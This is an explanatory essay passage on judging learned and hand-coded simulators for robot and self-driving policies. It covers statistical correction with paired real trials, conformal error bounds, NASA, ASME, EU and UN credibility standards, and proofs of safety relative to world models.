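Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 20 further scenes, it succeeds 12 times on the robot (60%) and 15 times in the simulator (75%). The simulator overestimates the success rate by 15 percentage points in these scenes, so the corrected estimate for the robot is 80 − 15 = 65%.

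The general formula is

$$\hat p = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(\bar s_N - \bar s_n),$$

where $\bar y_n$ is the real success rate in the $n$ paired scenes, $\bar s_n$ is the simulated rate in the same scenes, and $\bar s_N$ is the simulated rate in the $N$ other scenes. The example uses a weight $\lambda$ of 1. If both groups of scenes are random samples of the same situations, $\bar s_N$ and $\bar s_n$ have the same expected value. The term in brackets is then zero on average, and the expected value of $\hat p$ is the true success rate, however bad the simulator is.

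The simulator affects how precise the estimate is. Suppose the real and simulated outcomes in the example agreed in 17 of the 20 pairs, and the other three succeeded only in simulation. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then about 8 points, compared with 11 for the 20 real trials alone. Without the simulator, the engineer would need about 17 more real trials to get the same precision.

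With the best weight and plenty of simulated runs, the variance falls from $\sigma^2/n$ to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(1 - \rho^2),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single real outcome and $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes in the same scene. Twenty real trials are then worth $20/(1 - \rho^2)$:

| Correlation between paired outcomes | Value of 20 real trials |
|---|---|
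| 0 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 105 |

This correlation compares individual runs, whereas the earlier ones compared policies' average scores, so HF-WM's 0.983 cannot go into the formula. For SkeLAM, the correlation over all 105 runs was 0.25, so the simulator would add the equivalent of about one real trial to 20. If the success rate is 50% in both reality and simulation, a correlation of 0.9 requires the outcomes to agree in 95% of scenes. Even then, the 20 real trials are equivalent to 105 only with many simulated runs. With 200, they are equivalent to about 76.

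Two papers from 2025 apply this idea to robots. *Sim2Val*, by Luo, Yang and colleagues, uses *control variates*, the standard statistical name for the correction above. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, by Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, presents SureSim, which uses a related method called *prediction-powered inference* to produce both an estimate of the real success rate and an interval for it. In tests on robot-arm policies with a hand-coded physics simulator, SureSim needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials for an equally tight interval. This is roughly the saving that the formula above gives for a correlation of 0.45 to 0.5 between paired outcomes.

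The correction also accounts for an unreliable automatic judge, if the same judge scores all the simulated runs and people score the real ones. The judge's errors then become part of the bias that the pairs measure. But these errors weaken the correlation between simulated and real outcomes, so the engineer saves fewer trials.

The guarantee depends on how she chooses the data. If she trains the simulator on the same 20 real trials she uses as pairs, it may look more accurate on those trials than it is on others. Choosing the weight $\lambda$ from the same 20 pairs also introduces a small bias, which she can avoid by fixing $\lambda$ in advance or estimating it from other trials. To learn how the policy handles wet blocks, she has to include wet blocks in some of the paired scenes.

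She also needs a simulator in which the policy can run by itself. Replaying recorded actions, as in the HF-WM and SkeLAM studies, can supply the simulated half of each pair, but not the additional simulated runs, which have no recorded actions to replay.

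## Deciding what a simulator may be trusted for

Engineers accept a simulator for a stated use and range of conditions. A simulator that predicts well how objects slide on a dry table at speeds up to 2 metres per second may be useless for a wet one. The engineer therefore has to know where the range ends and how large the errors inside it can be.

### Drawing the boundary

In its *Handbook for Models and Simulations*, NASA (2026) defines a simulator's *domain of validation* as the region of inputs where the simulator agrees with measurements. One successful comparison validates a single point, so engineers repeat the comparison with different inputs until the validated points enclose a region. NASA advises them to decide beforehand what counts as agreement, so that the results cannot influence the criterion.

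For a hand-coded simulator, the engineer can often use parameter ranges to describe the region where it can be trusted. Suppose she wants to push blocks of 50 to 200 grams at 0.5 to 2 metres per second, on surfaces with a friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4. Testing every combination of the lowest and highest values takes eight tests, and she can add a few from inside the ranges. Coulomb's law of friction makes it reasonable to trust the simulator between these points. This would be less reasonable for tall blocks, which may start to tip over at a speed between two tested speeds.

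Engineers can also find a simulator's limits by reading its equations. NASA gives the example of a model that treats a gas as thermodynamically perfect. The model works at subsonic and low supersonic speeds but may fail for a spacecraft entering a planet's atmosphere, where the gas gets very hot. Someone who knows the assumption can rule out that use without testing the model.

The region where a learned simulator can be trusted depends on which conditions its data cover, and checking the range of each quantity separately can be misleading. If the recordings include slow pushes on bare and waxed tables but fast pushes only on bare ones, they cover the full ranges of speed and friction but include no fast push on wax. To find such gaps, the engineer can divide each quantity into bins and count the recordings in every combination. Five quantities with four bins each give 1,024 combinations,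 so ten recordings of each would take more than 10,000. She may not need recordings of every combination, since Kang and colleagues' video models handled many new combinations of familiar objects, but she should test the simulator on some of the missing ones. Conditions that nobody listed, such as the lighting, can matter too. Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble flags some of these, but not errors that all the networks share.

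Knowing which conditions the data cover is also useful during a simulation. Suppose 150 of 1,000 simulated rollouts enter conditions that the data do not cover, and the policy succeeds in 765 of the other 850. The engineer can report a success rate between 76.5%, if the 150 all fail, and 91.5%, if they all succeed. The missing coverage therefore leaves 15 percentage points of uncertainty in the simulated success rate.

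NASA acknowledges that research and exploration projects often have to use simulators outside the conditions in which they were validated. The accuracy of the underlying physics matters more in those cases. A purely learned simulator has no hand-coded physics to support such use.

### Bounding the error with conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s and 2000s, turns past errors into a bound on the next one. It needs only predictions and outcomes, so it works on any simulator. To bound the error in where the block stops, the engineer does the following:

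1. Choose a measure of error $R$, here the distance between the predicted and real stopping points.
2. Record $n$ new slides that played no part in building the simulator, and compute the error for each.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error $q$.
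4. Predict that the next block will stop within $q$ of the simulated one.

With 99 slides and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3 centimetres, then the bound is 3 centimetres. The guarantee is

$$P(R_{n+1} \le q) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

If the new slide comes from the same process as the 99 others, an assumption called *exchangeability*, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than $q$. This proof does not depend on how good the simulator is, though a poor simulator will have a large $q$.

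The 90% is an average over the sets of slides that the engineer might have recorded. For one particular set of 99, the true rate usually lies between about 83% and 95%. The 90% is also an average over kinds of slides. If one push in ten happens on a wet table, a 90% bound could hold for every dry push and fail for every wet one. An engineer who needs the 90% rate to hold on wet tables has to collect a separate set of slides on wet tables.

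To bound the error over a whole rollout, an engineer can let $R$ be the largest error at any step. Each rollout then counts as one case, and a 90% bound needs at least nine rollouts. Bounding each of 200 steps separately, with failure rates that add up to 10%, would need at least 1,999 rollouts.

### What a new policy does to the bound

The ranking argument fails when the next case comes from a different process, as it does when the policy changes. Suppose the 99 slides all started at 1 metre per second or less, and the engineer then retrains the policy, which now releases the block at 2 metres per second. If the simulator extends its recorded curve in a straight line, its prediction is 17 centimetres short, even though the error bound was 3 centimetres.

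If a share $d$ of the new policy's cases falls outside the overlap with the old distribution, the bound still holds with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha - d$, or at least 70% when $\alpha = 0.1$ and $d = 0.2$. But the engineer rarely knows $d$ before she runs the new policy. She can give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones, but this helps only if the old policy sometimes did what the new one does.

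Training a policy in the simulator makes the problem worse because it tends to lead the policy towards the simulator's errors. Recording fresh real rollouts of the finished policy restores the guarantee. Using these rollouts to improve the policy means recording another set afterwards.

### Errors that randomised tests can remove

More real data does not remove every error. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap and Think Like a Scientist* (2026) separates the simulator error that randomised real tests can remove from the error they cannot. In a randomised test, chance decides which action the robot takes, so the choice is unrelated to hidden conditions.

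Suppose half the tables have a coat of wax that doesn't show up in the camera images. The friction coefficient is 0.2 on wax and 0.3 on bare wood. The person who made the recordings knew which tables had wax, and released the block at 1 metre per second on those and at 2 on the others. The block slid 25 centimetres after the slow pushes and 68 after the fast ones. A learned simulator can reproduce both distances exactly, and testing it on held-out recordings by the same person will reveal no error. But a policy that can't detect the wax will use both speeds on both kinds of table, and the block will then slide an average of 21 centimetres after slow pushes and 85 after fast ones.

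If the robot picks the speed at random, the recordings show these averages, and retraining can correct the simulator. But random pushes do not reveal which kind of table is under the block. After a fast push, the block stops at 68 or 102 centimetres, so a prediction of 85 is off by 17 either way. Reducing this error requires a better sensor or an earlier push on the same table that reveals the friction. Random pushes on these two surfaces also provide no information about a third.

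### Credibility standards

Several engineering bodies have written rules for deciding when to rely on a simulation. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew out of reforms after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Its 43 requirements bind a project only when a directive cites them, but NASA highly recommends them for critical decisions. Before releasing a simulator, developers assess its data, verification and validation, and list its permissible uses. Users then check their proposed use against that list, and later assess the inputs, the uncertainty and the robustness of the results.

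NASA's 2026 handbook adds guidance on AI, which treats chatbots and video generators as mostly outside the standard unless they predict how a real system will respond. A video model that stands in for a robot does this, so the standard is relevant to it. Much of the advice suits learned simulators, such as using validation data independent of the training data, covering abnormal conditions, looking for coincidental patterns, and checking that the training data are not unrealistically clean.

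Other parts of the handbook fit learned simulators badly. It suggests showing that there are enough data to fit every parameter of an AI model with the necessary confidence. But a network's weights have no single correct values, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights without changing any prediction. The handbook also calls it essential that engineers can trace uncertainties to governing equations, which a purely learned simulator lacks. NASA lets projects tailor the standard with approval, so a project could propose other evidence, such as a conformal bound.

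ASME has separate standards for solid mechanics (V&V 10), fluid flow and heat transfer (V&V 20), and medical devices (V&V 40). V&V 40 requires more evidence when a decision depends heavily on the simulation and a wrong decision could do serious harm. The same principle applies to learned simulators.

V&V 20 is harder to apply to them. It compares the difference between simulation and measurement, $E = S - D$, with a combined uncertainty:

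$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2}.$$

The three terms stand for numerical error, uncertain inputs and measurement error. Suppose the simulated block slides 170 millimetres and the real one 185, so $E$ is −15. If the numerical uncertainty is 1 millimetre and the other two are 5 each, $u_{\text{val}}$ is about 7. The 15-millimetre difference is more than twice $u_{\text{val}}$, so the equations probably leave something out. With a learned simulator, the engineer can still compute $E$ and the measurement uncertainty, but she cannot estimate the numerical term separately.

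### The European rules, clause by clause

Driving regulators have turned similar principles into conditions for approval. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems for fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a predefined area. Part 4 of its Annex III sets out how to assess the credibility of simulation evidence. The result of that assessment defines the "envelope" in which a manufacturer may use the simulator. Part 4 does not exclude learned simulators. The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, but the table below follows the original text.

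| Demand | Can a learned simulator meet it? |
|---|---|
| Store each version used for approval and trace results to it | Yes, by storing the weights, code and settings |
| Show that the validation data cover the intended functions | Partly; conditions that nobody listed can also affect the output |
| Measure the variance of random models and make runs repeatable | Yes, with many seeds and a fixed software and hardware setup |
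| Justify the accepted difference between simulation and reality | Yes, for a stated use |
| Check the code, using exact solutions where applicable | Only the surrounding code and simple test cases |
| Search the input range for unstable or unrealistic behaviour | Partly; images can vary in too many ways |
| Estimate numerical errors and keep them small | Only errors such as rounding or too few sampling steps |
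| Find the most influential parameters and calibrate them | For physical inputs, if it has any; hardly for weights |
| Compare results with the real world on stated measures | Yes |
| Quantify uncertainty in inputs, parameters and model structure | Partly, for example by comparing differently built models |

The main difficulty is verification. The Commission wants it to provide assurance that a simulator will behave realistically even for inputs that nobody can test. Checking that a physics simulator solves its equations correctly gives some of that assurance, as long as the equations hold for those inputs. Checking a neural network's code gives very little, because the code can run correctly even when the weights are badly trained.

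The regulation defines a parameter as a number that people cannot observe directly and must infer from data, which describes a neural network's weights quite well. Under the clause on parameters, the manufacturer would then have to find the critical weights and give each a probability distribution or confidence interval. That would take enormous effort and reveal little about whether a simulated car brakes correctly.

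The validation scenarios have to be sufficient to show that the simulator will perform the same way outside them, which is difficult for any simulator. A manufacturer can argue from a known law if the physics is hand-coded, but with a learned simulator it would have to add tests or narrow the permitted use.

A manufacturer could also give the learned simulator a smaller role. The assessment depends on the possible harm and on how much the simulated results influence the driving system. If engineers use the simulator only to find dangerous scenes to stage on a test track, the authority might accept less evidence for it.

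### The new UN rules

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The package includes UN Regulation 185, for countries where an authority approves vehicles, and a global technical regulation that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A UN notice (2026) explains that Regulation 185 takes effect on the date it specifies, except in countries that object or opt out.

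According to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, monitoring of vehicles in use and a *safety case*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A June proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

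This approach leaves more room for a learned simulator than a list of required calculations does, but it relies more on the assessor's judgement. In March 2026, officials were also developing a document on how to interpret the rules, according to session records in GlobalAutoRegs.

### What driving companies use and publish

In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's world model Genie 3. It generates camera images and matching data for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or the weather. Waymo presents it as a way to simulate events too rare to record, such as meeting a tornado or an elephant. Wayve, a self-driving company in London, describes its December 2025 model GAIA-3 as a tool for safety evaluation that can repeat a recorded drive with the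 car on a different path.

Waymo and Wayve have published only part of the validation an approval authority would need. Waymo's announcement relies on example videos. Wayve's technical report on the earlier GAIA-2 (2025) measures how closely generated images and motion resemble real ones, and whether road users appear where the inputs place them. These checks do not show whether a driving policy collides as often in simulation as on the road.

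*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a more informative test for a simpler kind of learned simulator, which predicts how road users move without generating images. Each simulator receives about a second of recorded traffic and generates 32 continuations, each 8 seconds long. The test uses these to estimate the probability of different speeds, distances and collisions, then scores the simulator by how probable the real recording is under those estimates. A simulator that always predicts the same manoeuvre scores badly if drivers could plausibly have done something else. But the recorded drivers were reacting to the recorded car, so a high score does not show that the simulator can predict how they would react to a new policy that brakes harder.

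Learned simulators could help most with rare events, which are also the hardest cases to validate. A company can hardly collect enough drives near tornadoes to check its simulated ones. General video can teach a model what a tornado looks like, but not how strongly the wind pushes a car or what the lidar returns. The simulation can still help find failures. If the policy drives towards flying debris, engineers can investigate why, and the fault may be worth fixing even if the simulated wind was unrealistic. If the policy handles the scene well, that is much weaker evidence that it would handle a real tornado, since the simulation may have left out what makes the real event dangerous.

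### Proofs about a simulated world

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, which testing cannot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving that an AI system is safe relative to a model of the world. The world model describes what follows from the system's actions, and a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or a bound on the probability that it does not. The paper argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety with high confidence.

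Suppose the specification is that the block must not slide past the edge of the table, 30 centimetres away. The world model allows any friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4, and the gripper releases the block at 1 metre per second with an error of up to 5%. The longest possible slide combines the highest speed with the lowest friction:

$$d_{\max} = \frac{1.05^2}{2 \times 0.2 \times 9.81} \approx 0.28 \text{ metres}.$$

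This proves that the block stays on the table for every allowed friction and speed. But if the table slopes down by 1 degree in the direction of the push, the same block slides 31 centimetres and falls off. The proof is valid, but only for a world model that doesn't include the slope. The main objection to the proposal is that a proof about a model applies to reality only as far as the model matches it.

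One reply is that a world model for a proof can be cautious instead of accurate. If the model also allows for slopes of up to 2 degrees, the engineer can restore the proof by reducing the release speed to 0.93 metres per second. The extra caution shortens the block's slide on a level table with a friction coefficient of 0.30 from 17 centimetres to 15. This works for errors that somebody has thought to include. For other errors, the robot can monitor whether its observations still fit the model and switch to a simpler, safer policy if they do not, but it has to switch before the block leaves the gripper. A proof's assumptions are also explicit, so critics know what to measure and could settle the dispute about the slope with a spirit level.

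These replies do less to support learned simulators. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the assurance they offer, and place trained black-box simulators near the bottom. Proof methods exist for small networks, but a video model can have billions of weights, and the engineer would have to define "the block fell" in terms of pixels. Even a successful proof would establish only that the simulator never shows a fall, which could also be true of a simulator that wrongly shows success.

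A proof is more feasible for a simpler learned model that predicts positions, and conformal prediction can extend the proven bound to the real table. Suppose the proof shows that the simulated block slides at most 26 centimetres, and a conformal bound limits the prediction error to 3 centimetres with 95% probability. The real block then slides at most 29 centimetres with at least 95% probability. This guarantee depends on new pushes resembling the recorded ones, so the engineer needs new recordings whenever the policy changes.
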